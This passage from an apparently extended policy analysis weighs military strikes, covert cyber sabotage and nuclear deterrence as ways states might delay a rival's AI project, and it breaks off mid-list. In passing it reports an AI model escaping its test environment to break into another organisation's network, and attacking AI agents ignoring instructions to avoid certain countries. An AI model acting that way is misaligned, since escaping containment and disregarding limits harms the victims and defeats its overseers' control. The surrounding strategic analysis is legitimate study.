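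The target can also change who uses its chips. In peacetime, competing companies divide a country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to the strongest company for AI research alone. In the strike model, the leading company receives 90% of both the country's surviving compute and everything built afterwards. If this happens in the same month as a medium attack, the delay almost disappears.

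Suppose the leading company owns a fifth of the country's compute (an invented figure) and uses 37% of that for customers, as the strike model assumes. This leaves it with 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of those that survive, or 9% of the original total. The leading project has lost only 29% of its research compute. If the factories have also lost 90% of their output, the same proportions apply to new chips, and the project's delay falls from the 25 months in the table's last row to about four.

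A limited attack could even speed the project up. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the chips already in American data centres would still work. A frightened American government might pool them, and the leading company could end up with more compute than if China had done nothing.

The model probably makes pooling look too easy. The surviving chips would be of different types and spread across many buildings, and connecting or moving them would take longer than a month. Pooling would also take the chips away from other users. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over half of government agencies are adopting AI agents, and that these agents already handle complex tasks in banking, healthcare and emergency response. A government at war might need some of those services more than faster AI research.

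Pooling also helps less if a country has already done it. If the leading company had owned 60% of national compute before the attack instead of 20%, its research compute would fall by about three-quarters even after pooling. This could matter for China, because CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will centralise its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to the American ones. China would then have little left to pool in an emergency, while the United States, with several large competing companies, would have a lot.

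### Whether the target would keep building

The strike model assumes that the target goes on building at the planned rate whatever the cost. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers would be reluctant to back new data centres that might be destroyed, so the government would have to pay for them. Finding the money would probably be the easier part of keeping up that rate. Replacing all $670 billion of this year's American spending would cost about 2% of national output, and the United States spent 9% on defence in 1964.

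Labour and materials are harder to find quickly. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) lists the limited number of electricians and other skilled workers, and growing public opposition to data centres, among the constraints on AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) says the industry depends on transformers, copper cable, rare earth magnets and optical fibre. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese export controls on critical minerals have already delayed American data centre projects and raised their costs. China would have strong reason to tighten them during a conflict. Even if it kept selling parts, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that some components could carry hidden Chinese "trojan horses" into the most sensitive American data centres.

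In the table above, halving the pace of construction lengthens the delay in reaching nine times today's compute from one month to eight. The strike model therefore probably understates the delay from an attack on data centres alone, though eight months is below the model's range of one to five years.

The assumption about software is more important and harder to check. The three-year limit assumes that AI will take over much of AI research and keep accelerating it. If software progress requires large experiments, a target that had lost its clusters would progress more slowly, and the attack would buy more time. Chinese laboratories have done well with much less compute, which is some evidence against that requirement. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to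 14. But those laboratories were following a leader whose models they could study, so their success is weak evidence of how fast the leader could advance with a tenth of its chips.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence about damage and repair. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and Amazon said that water used to put out fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery.

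On 30 April, Amazon still expected repairs to its Middle East data centres to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). A few days later, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Repeated attacks may explain part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* says that Iran hit the sites several times and that more strikes were still possible under an uneasy truce.

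Cloud companies normally run each service in several buildings so that customers do not notice if one building fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this failed because Iran damaged several sites at once. Companies had planned for accidents, which rarely affect several sites on the same day.

The attacks support the view that data centres are easy to damage, since a modest number of drones and missiles put large sites out of action for months. They also show that states will attack such sites in wartime. About a month later, an Oracle data centre in Dubai was also damaged, and Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Analysts quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the United States had attacked data centres as well.

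But this evidence is hard to apply to an AI project. These were cloud data centres near Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons. Amazon lost the use of a few sites, out of more than ten thousand data centres worldwide. A company in that position could move an AI project elsewhere, so a building that takes half a year to repair need not delay the project by half a year. However, an attacker who wanted to stop a project would also try to destroy the chips, and replacing those might take longer than repairing a roof and a power supply.

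### Dozens of targets or hundreds

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The strike model gives several dozen, but the two figures may be closer than they look because the model counts sites. Its author notes that destroying one site might mean hitting several data halls or factory buildings separately. Forty sites with five to ten such buildings each would make 200 to 400 targets. The essay doesn't list its targets, and "AI-related" could also cover laboratories and power stations.

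Data centres are also getting larger. The Modern War Institute describes an 11-gigawatt campus under development in Texas and a proposed one in Utah that would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline. A large traditional data centre needs about 20 megawatts, so the Texas campus would use as much power as about 550 of them. If much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen campuses of this size, an attacker will have fewer sites to find, but each will be spread over a larger area and governments will have more reason to defend it.

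Ukraine has struck dozens of refineries, depots, airfields and factories in Russia, a nuclear power, but it did so over years of open war. An attacker that wanted to stop an AI project would have much less time, because it would have to find dozens of sites and destroy most of them before the target could move its research elsewhere or retaliate.

By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are vulnerable because the leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. They also argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The strike model's results support them on the supply chain, which produced the longest delays of any single kind of target. The results give less support to attacking data centres alone.

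The disagreement about time is smaller than it first appears. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off the most dangerous forms of superintelligence for some years, until states can check on each other more reliably. A delay of one to five years might be enough if governments used it to negotiate. The strike model's author doubts that they would, because the target would have just suffered a major attack and would probably move its research into protected sites under military control.

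### What protection would cost

An owner can make attacks less effective by hardening its data centres, hiding them, spreading them out or keeping spare capacity. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that an owner has to pay for most of these measures in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Partial protection may also achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever the owner has left exposed.

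**Hardening** means making a site better able to survive a hit. The main obstacle is heat. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to the Modern War Institute, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the owner must remove. Some large data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Putting such a building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, by the estimate in the first section, and a project that builds that slowly may lose the race.

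An owner could bury part of its compute and leave the rest on the surface. In the last row of the table, a tenth of the chips survive. If a fifth of both existing and new chips survived instead, the delay would fall from 25 months to 18. A small protected reserve therefore helps more than its size suggests, especially if the government also pools the remaining compute. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise against drastic hardening, partly because a rival could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

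Protection against spies is a separate expense. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites for running AI models that builders could make today with proven technology. They keep systems strictly separate and use links that let data travel in only one direction. These features guard against theft and tampering, which a thick roof would not, but they would not stop a missile.

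Data centre buildings are hard to conceal. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls them costly to conceal, and an American company would also need permits, investors and a grid connection. The work inside is easier to hide. If an attacker cannot tell which of forty sites is training the most dangerous model, it has to destroy all of them or accept a high chance of missing the right one. CSIS expects China to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses to avoid provoking a clash before it is ready. Secrecy also carries a risk, since a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst.

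A week after the first strikes in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommended **dispersal** as the remedy. Dispersal suits data centres that answer users' requests, because each site can work alone. Training a single large model across distant sites is harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are slower than those inside one building. Google nonetheless reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, all of which it controlled.

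Delaney expects protecting American AI development in this way to take a lot of time, effort and money, perhaps enough to let China catch up. Commercial incentives also favour concentration. Companies are building huge campuses where land and energy are cheap, and 67% of planned American data centres are in rural areas. Building away from cities would reduce civilian deaths in an attack, but it does not divide the compute into smaller pieces.

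**Redundancy** means having more than the project needs, so that it can absorb losses. Copies of a model's weights are the cheapest kind, although each copy is another target for theft. Spare chips are expensive because they earn nothing while idle and soon become outdated. Mueller suggests that allies could hold some of the spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes the resilience of the whole AI industry central to its strategy for avoiding war.

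Chip factories are the hardest thing to duplicate. *The Closing Window* discusses a possible new method of making AI chips without today's enormous plants, but calls it unlikely in the near term. For now, a country can spread its data centres across a continent and still depend on a few factories for all the chips it will install next year.

### How the United States and China differ as targets

Many of the chip factories are in Taiwan. The island's leading chipmaker, TSMC, mainly supplies American companies. China could reach TSMC's factories there much more easily than data centres in Texas, and it could stop their exports with a blockade. Doing so would reduce future American compute without an attack on American soil, though it might still start a war with the United States.

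Stopping TSMC's factories would also hurt China, because Chinese companies depend heavily on chips from the American firm Nvidia, which they buy legally or smuggle in, and TSMC makes those too. Both countries would then rely mostly on the chips they already had, and by the estimate above, the United States has about ten times as many. China would still have SMIC, its leading chipmaker, and might slowly narrow the gap, but SMIC would then be an obvious target for American retaliation.

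The United States has no comparable reason to attack Taiwan's factories, because it would be cutting off its own supply. An American attack on China's AI project would have to concentrate on SMIC and data centres in mainland China. China has less compute and therefore fewer large sites to hit, but outsiders also know less about where its chips are. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. That advice suggests the practical questions are still open.

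A Chinese first strike on American compute looks harder still. The strike model's author calls it almost infeasible, because China would have to hit many more targets with forces that are less able to operate far from home. War on the Rocks warns against relying on distance for protection, citing Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf. But those targets were hundreds of kilometres from the attacker, and the Pacific is thousands of kilometres wide. The Modern War Institute thinks that their location gives data centres inside the United States or China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

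Neither country keeps all its compute at home. American and Chinese companies are building data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, to serve the region around Singapore. In a conflict, China might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centres there, which would remove some compute without destroying anything. American data centres in the Gulf have already proved vulnerable. Spreading compute abroad adds redundancy, but the owner then depends on other governments to defend the sites and keep them open.

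China has more to gain from a short delay than the United States, but less ability to cause one. If the best Chinese models are only two or three months behind, as Asia Society estimates, a six-month delay to the American project could put China in front, while delaying China would only lengthen the American lead. China could not count on keeping its advantage, since the United States would probably strike back at China's smaller stock of chips. The strike model's author expects that China would then be further behind than when it started.

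## Covert sabotage against a rival that has its own advanced AI

A state that openly attacked a peer's data centres and chip factories would have to hit dozens of sites and take the blame. It might instead sabotage the rival's project covertly and deny responsibility. If that worked, the state would delay the project without starting a war, and the case against acting alone would be much weaker.

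### Why secrecy looks like the way round the problem

States have often tried covert sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so sabotage did not risk starting one, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the states attacking them.

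Covert action can also be very cheap. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. Delaney regards cyberattacks between rivals as already normal, but missile strikes on civilian data centres as far outside accepted behaviour.

By the test in the first section, a covert operation that delays a peer by half a year is worthwhile only if the chance of major escalation is below 0.3%. That chance is the probability that the target identifies the attacker, multiplied by the probability that it then escalates. If exposure carried a 10% risk of escalation, the same as an open attack, the attacker would have to be 97% sure of staying hidden. If the target would probably tolerate a small operation, and exposure carried only a 1% risk, a 70% chance of staying hidden would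 be enough.

The attacker can't be sure whether its sabotage will provoke a nuclear response. Mueller is confident that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke one, but he doubts that anyone knows in advance where the threshold is. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

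AI could make it harder to identify an attacker. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to imitate another country's coding style, or to attack with no clear operator behind them. In July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the incident as proof that AI can carry out a whole intrusion by itself. After a case like that, a state caught sabotaging a rival could plausibly blame a runaway model. A nervous government could also mistake a runaway model for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent state.

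Deniability is less useful to an attacker that wants the rival to change its policy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who is responsible. That is plausible when the target knows it has been attacked, but if its engineers attribute the failure to an ordinary bug, its leaders have no reason to reconsider their policy.

### How much damage can stay hidden

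Mueller also observes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may have smaller effects. In AI training, for example, developers save copies of a model at intervals, so after a failure they can restart from the last good copy. They lose roughly the work done since that copy, plus the time it takes to find and remove the fault. An obvious failure might set them back a few days. Corruption that nobody notices for four months could delay them by four months or more, but it would have to be slight enough to escape engineers who test the model constantly.

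Delaney describes how China could do more harm with less direct damage. It might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to trust its own models in military work. A false claim requires no access to those runs, but it gives up secrecy, and the United States may not believe it.

Repetition makes covert action harder. Once the target works out how an intruder got in, it can close that route and search its other systems for the same weakness, so each operation may use up a way in that took months to prepare. The risk of exposure also adds up: if each operation has a 3% chance of being caught, there is a 26% chance that the target catches at least one in ten. An attacker might accept that risk if every operation delayed the rival's project by another six months, but later operations will probably cause shorter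 delays.

A target that is sabotaged repeatedly will also isolate its project. It can cut training systems off from outside networks, vet its staff and inspect the parts it buys. These measures slow the target down, which benefits the attacker, but they also shut out the attacker's spies. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI-assisted monitoring makes projects very resistant to sabotage, threats to stop them will rest on missiles alone, a situation it describes as dangerously unstable.

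### Knowing which project to sabotage, and when

Sabotage also has to hit the right project at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold describes four difficulties in doing this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The things outsiders can count, such as chips and data centres, are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent far less on its R1 model than American laboratories spent on comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

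The second difficulty is speed, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts understand what happened. The third is the number of places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on the most advanced models in the United States alone, some spread over several sites. The fourth is that spying can itself cause a crisis. A government that finds a foreign agent in a laboratory cannot easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the project or to steal from it. The government may also feed false information to foreign agencies to make its project look less advanced than it is.

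Nuclear programmes gave outsiders better evidence than AI projects do. According to the Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949. Some senior officials in Washington doubted the result until they saw more evidence. Experts might disagree for a long time about whether superintelligence had arrived.

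Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms when only one project is dangerous. Suppose a country has 40 large AI sites and one houses the project a rival fears. The rival's analysts recognise the dangerous site 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each ordinary site 10% of the time. On average they will suspect 4.8 sites, each with only a 19% chance of being the right one. The rival could sabotage all of them, but it would risk exposure about five times, mostly to disrupt ordinary businesses. In Arnold's example of such a mistake, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the American government takes this for a bid for superintelligence.

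Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to learn what it wants. They also expect the dangerous stage to be long. It would begin with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help, and they note that most projections put superintelligence months to years later. They say that David Abecassis, a critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

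Delaney also expects months or years, and thinks a sudden leap would be surprising given how steadily AI has improved. Delaney adds that if progress is slow enough, no country may gain a decisive lead, and a rival then has no reason to attack. Sabotage is useful when progress falls between these extremes. Several months would probably be enough for an attacker that already had access to the right systems, but might not be for one that still had to recruit an insider, find a way in and persuade its own leaders that the evidence was good.

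China probably has the easier task here. Arnold thinks American laboratories are less secure than Chinese ones, and that China's government faces fewer constraints in catching spies at home. Americans can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but they learn little from them about unpublished work. But Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still underestimate it.

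### How a rival's own AI helps it to resist

Until this year, there was little evidence that a peer's own AI helps it resist attack. Many computer intrusions exploit a software flaw that the defender has not yet fixed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, such discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

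In April, Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to companies and other organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

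Repair was much slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies working on their own code were faster, and used another Anthropic model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A large AI project would be like those companies when repairing its own code, but it also depends on open-source software that volunteers maintain.

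Faster discovery shortens the time a saboteur can use a secret flaw. Suppose a defender takes a year on average to discover a flaw that the attacker already knows about, and two weeks to repair it. The attacker can use it for about 12.5 months. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, this falls to 1.7 months. Another tenfold speedup cuts it to about 0.6 months, which is mostly repair time. Of these figures, only the two weeks comes from Anthropic. An attacker who wants to prepare now and strike at the critical moment, perhaps a year later, would have to keep finding new ways in.

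Anthropic sells these models, so independent evidence is useful. Epoch AI found a large spike in the flaws discovered at 21 organisations when Mythos Preview came out, but considers it unclear how large a practical advance the model represents. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses all publicly disclosed flaws to compare large American technology companies that had early access with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and kept repairing reported flaws as fast as before.

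Mosk found no sign that attackers had exploited the additional flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number did not change. So the extra disclosures neither helped nor hindered attackers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gained more in 2026

Security companies and officials have been much gloomier. Kapko's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (2026) reported that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, believe the advantage has passed from defenders to attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited "defender's window" before the most dangerous capabilities spread.

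*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a single operator who used several hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program at the end of August. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and reached their first victim in under four hours. They then broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator had used a cheap model that anyone can download. The agents also ignored instructions to avoid 28 countries, which should worry any government planning a covert operation against one laboratory.

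Schools are poor stand-ins for a leading AI project, though, because they had not protected themselves against publicly known flaws, whereas a large project has specialists, money and a powerful model of its own. In the mathematical model in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI makes attackers four times faster, and successful attacks increase disproportionately if defenders do not speed up as well. A country without strong AI is in that position, and so is one that depends on foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that the supplier can withdraw it, a problem that a peer with its own models does not have.

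Having good models is not enough either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), another mathematical paper, finds that the expected total of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws. A project that found every flaw within a day but took months to repair them would still be vulnerable.

So far, AI has helped attackers most against organisations that are slow to repair their systems, and defenders most where they had the better model first and could repair their own code. Between two states with similar AI, it is unclear which side AI would help more. James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, expects any leap in attack to bring a leap in defence, because the same capability can be used to find and fix the flaws an intruder would exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses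 instead that tools built for defence also help attackers, and that the balance may shift unpredictably.

The United States probably has the edge at present. The strongest models are American, and Anthropic gives only approved security professionals access to its models' full cyber capabilities. Mosk warns that restricted release leaves companies in different countries unequally protected, so American agencies may find more unpatched flaws in Chinese software than Chinese agencies find in American software. But Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the American government, found meaningful offensive ability in Chinese models too, and Asia Society estimates that the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. A lead that short is enough for one successful operation but not for a campaign lasting years.

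An attacker can also target the laboratory's suppliers instead. A power company or a maker of cooling equipment may be poorly defended, and a project's own AI cannot repair systems that belong to someone else. This kind of sabotage is the hardest for a peer to rule out, but it is likely to cause visible, local damage that a project with many sites can work around.

### Retaliation in kind and recovery

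A peer that suspects sabotage can retaliate in kind, and the AI models that search its own software for flaws can also search the attacker's. Suppose the attacker values a half-year delay to the rival's project at 50 and spends 20 on the operation, so it gains 30 if the rival doesn't retaliate. If the attacker would lose 50 from the same delay to its own project, a 60% chance of equal retaliation cancels the expected gain. If it values its own progress twice as much and would lose 100, a 30% chance is enough.

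Retaliation in kind deters the leader more than the follower. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The United States has more to lose from mutual sabotage than China does, and Mueller concludes that a state relying on punishment would probably have to threaten more than damage to the attacker's AI. That brings back the risk of escalation that covert action was supposed to avoid. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked, so Mueller considers better methods of identifying attackers clearly worth having.

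Fearon sees a possible benefit. If each side suspects the other has penetrated its military systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and both may become more reluctant to start one.

AI should also speed recovery. It can look for the altered code, check which saved copies of a model are sound and rewrite damaged software, work that now takes scarce specialists. However, direct evidence on recovery from state sabotage is lacking. AI also cannot quickly replace a burnt-out power transformer, and it needs working chips to run on. A project that suspects its model has been corrupted would have to rely on that model, or on an older and weaker one, to search for the corruption.

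### Acting before the rival can block the attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats an argument he first made with two RAND colleagues. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could use the new system to prevent any attack. Its rivals would therefore have to attack early, when they have the least evidence that the project is dangerous and the most reason to fear that attacking is a mistake.

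The argument is strongest if superintelligence arrives suddenly. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and at different times in different fields, so the veto would probably come piece by piece too. Protection against hacking could come first, since AI is already good at finding flaws and can repair software without building anything physical. Protection against missiles would take longer, because even a brilliant design needs factories, testing and trained crews. A peer might then become nearly immune to hacking while its buildings remained as exposed as before, and its rival would first lose the less dangerous way of stopping it.

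### Copies and stolen models

Even a well-timed operation may leave the capability intact. A careful owner keeps several copies of a finished model, at least one disconnected from any network. An attacker with a 90% chance of reaching each of five separate copies has only a 59% chance of reaching them all. Sabotage during training avoids this problem because the finished model does not exist yet, but the owner can resume from an earlier saved copy.

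A lagging state could also copy its rival's models instead of sabotaging them. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Delaney adds that if a follower can keep stealing models well into the period of rapid progress, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Mueller thinks China might prefer copying, letting American companies do the expensive pioneering while it concentrates on using the results. Sabotage would then be self-defeating, because it would damage the source of the stolen models and might expose the spies who take them.

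A stolen model is less useful to a state with fewer chips. If the United States has ten times China's compute, it can run about ten copies for every one that China runs, so its automated research could still pull ahead. Theft doesn't help a state that fears humans will lose control of the AI, because the dangerous model would then exist in two countries instead of one.

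## What nuclear deterrence protects, and whether AI could weaken it

Covert sabotage is tempting mainly because an open attack on a nuclear-armed rival could lead to nuclear war. How much this danger protects an AI project depends on what nuclear weapons can credibly deter, and on whether they will still deter once one side has much better AI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) raises the second question about the United States and China.

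Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. A state that lacks it could lose its whole arsenal in a surprise attack, so its threats are less credible. The United States protects its ability to retaliate by dividing its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened underground silos. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

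### From wrestling match to auction

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. James Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating the end of that requirement as the real nuclear revolution. A state with nuclear missiles can strike an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, even while losing on the battlefield.

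Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to go further wins. Suppose a nuclear war would do 10,000 units of harm to either side, using the first section's invented units. A state that values the disputed prize at 500 should accept a risk of up to 5%. An opponent that values it at 2,000 should accept up to 20%, so it can keep raising the risk until the first state gives up. This holds even if the first state has ten times as many tanks.

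North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Today its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have given it no noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop building his own. Kim would probably take greater risks to keep power than any foreign government would take to remove him.

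North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence because, as Fearon notes, it could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles. Its nuclear arsenal has not stopped the United States from sabotaging its weapons programme by cyberattack. Nuclear weapons protect a government's survival and core territory much better than they protect any particular laboratory or factory.

The surest way to stop an AI project for good is to occupy the country and take control of its chips, staff and records. The Allies ended Germany's nuclear work that way in 1945. No state can safely occupy a nuclear power, so an attacker is limited to bombing or sabotage, and the target can rebuild.

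Nuclear deterrence is less dependable against the bombing of a data centre than against an invasion. Kim Jong Un can deter an invasion because he cares more about the outcome than his enemies do, and so will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. In a crisis over superintelligence, both states might believe that their survival depended on what happened to the target's AI project. Neither could then count on the other to give in first.

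### Which attacks could bring nuclear retaliation

Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the same collection that a target's response depends mainly on how destructive and outrageous the attack is and on how clearly the target can identify the attacker. If another state bombed American AI sites from the air, the United States would know who had done it. The attack would also be highly destructive and outrageous, because crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. Mueller thinks the American nuclear arsenal does much to discourage an attack on that scale, and he says much the same of China's smaller arsenal. The threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't have to be very believable, because leaders take even a small chance of nuclear war seriously.

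At the other end, no one expects a nuclear response to a corrupted training run or a bribed engineer. The hard cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a single missile destroys a remote data centre and kills 20 people. A nuclear reply would be so disproportionate that a threat to make one would probably not be believed. The target would be more likely to retaliate with conventional missiles, and the nuclear danger would come from the exchanges that followed.

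A Ukrainian attack in June 2025 is some evidence of how high the threshold for a nuclear response can be. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had none, and could not have followed up by destroying the rest of Russia's arsenal. If the United States had attacked the same airfields, Moscow would have had to consider that a larger strike might be coming.

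A state can try to extend nuclear protection to smaller attacks. It might announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, or build its data centres near cities so that an attack would kill more people and make escalation more likely. Mueller warns that a precise red line also shows an opponent how far it can safely go, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. This is only weak evidence that vague threats work, because a rival might also be holding back to save its access to the grid for a war, or because it fears the same attack on its own grid.

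Nuclear weapons protect AI sites abroad less well than those at home. Iran hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf without provoking a nuclear response. The factories that make most American AI chips are in Taiwan, which Fearon lists among the places where nuclear powers might care enough to run serious risks. China has long treated Taiwan as a core interest. Beijing knows that an American president might well accept more danger to defend Texas than to defend a factory in Taiwan.

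### The arsenals, and what China's promise leaves open

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the three arsenals as follows in January 2025. The figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | Warheads in military stockpile | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 1,718 |
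| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 24 |

China had been adding about 100 warheads a year, so its total is probably higher now. The gap between 600 and 3,700 warheads matters much less in an auction than it would in a wrestling match, provided that enough Chinese weapons would survive an attack. But China's smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer weapons to find, which makes China the harder test of Fearon's argument.

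On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and it has repeated the promise ever since. Its small number of deployed warheads fits that policy, because a state planning to strike first would want more of them ready. Read literally, the promise means China would not use nuclear weapons against the United States even if American conventional missiles destroyed every large data centre in the country.

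No American planner could rely on that reading. The promise leaves unclear what China would do if conventional weapons began to destroy its nuclear missiles, or the radars and communications that control them. The Pentagon has judged in its annual reports on the Chinese military that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to such an attack, or to one with effects as severe as a nuclear strike. Chinese officials reject this judgment, which comes from a likely opponent. But bombers heading for dozens of data centres would first have to get past Chinese air defences, and Beijing might not be able to tell an attack on its AI project from the first stage of an attack on its nuclear forces. Foreign governments also cannot check whether China would keep a peacetime promise in such a war.

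The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. If China attacked American data centres with conventional missiles, it would therefore face an open threat of nuclear first use, backed by a larger arsenal than its own. Russia's doctrine also allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty.

### The case that a large AI lead could disarm a rival

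Nuclear deterrence depends on the target being able to retaliate. A state with much better AI might remove that ability in three ways, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who works with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It could destroy all of the target's weapons in what strategists call a splendid first strike, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the target launched.

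Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed account of how this might happen. An attacker has to meet six requirements at once:

1. Strike before the target can launch on warning, meaning before the first warhead lands.
2. Find and destroy its submarines.
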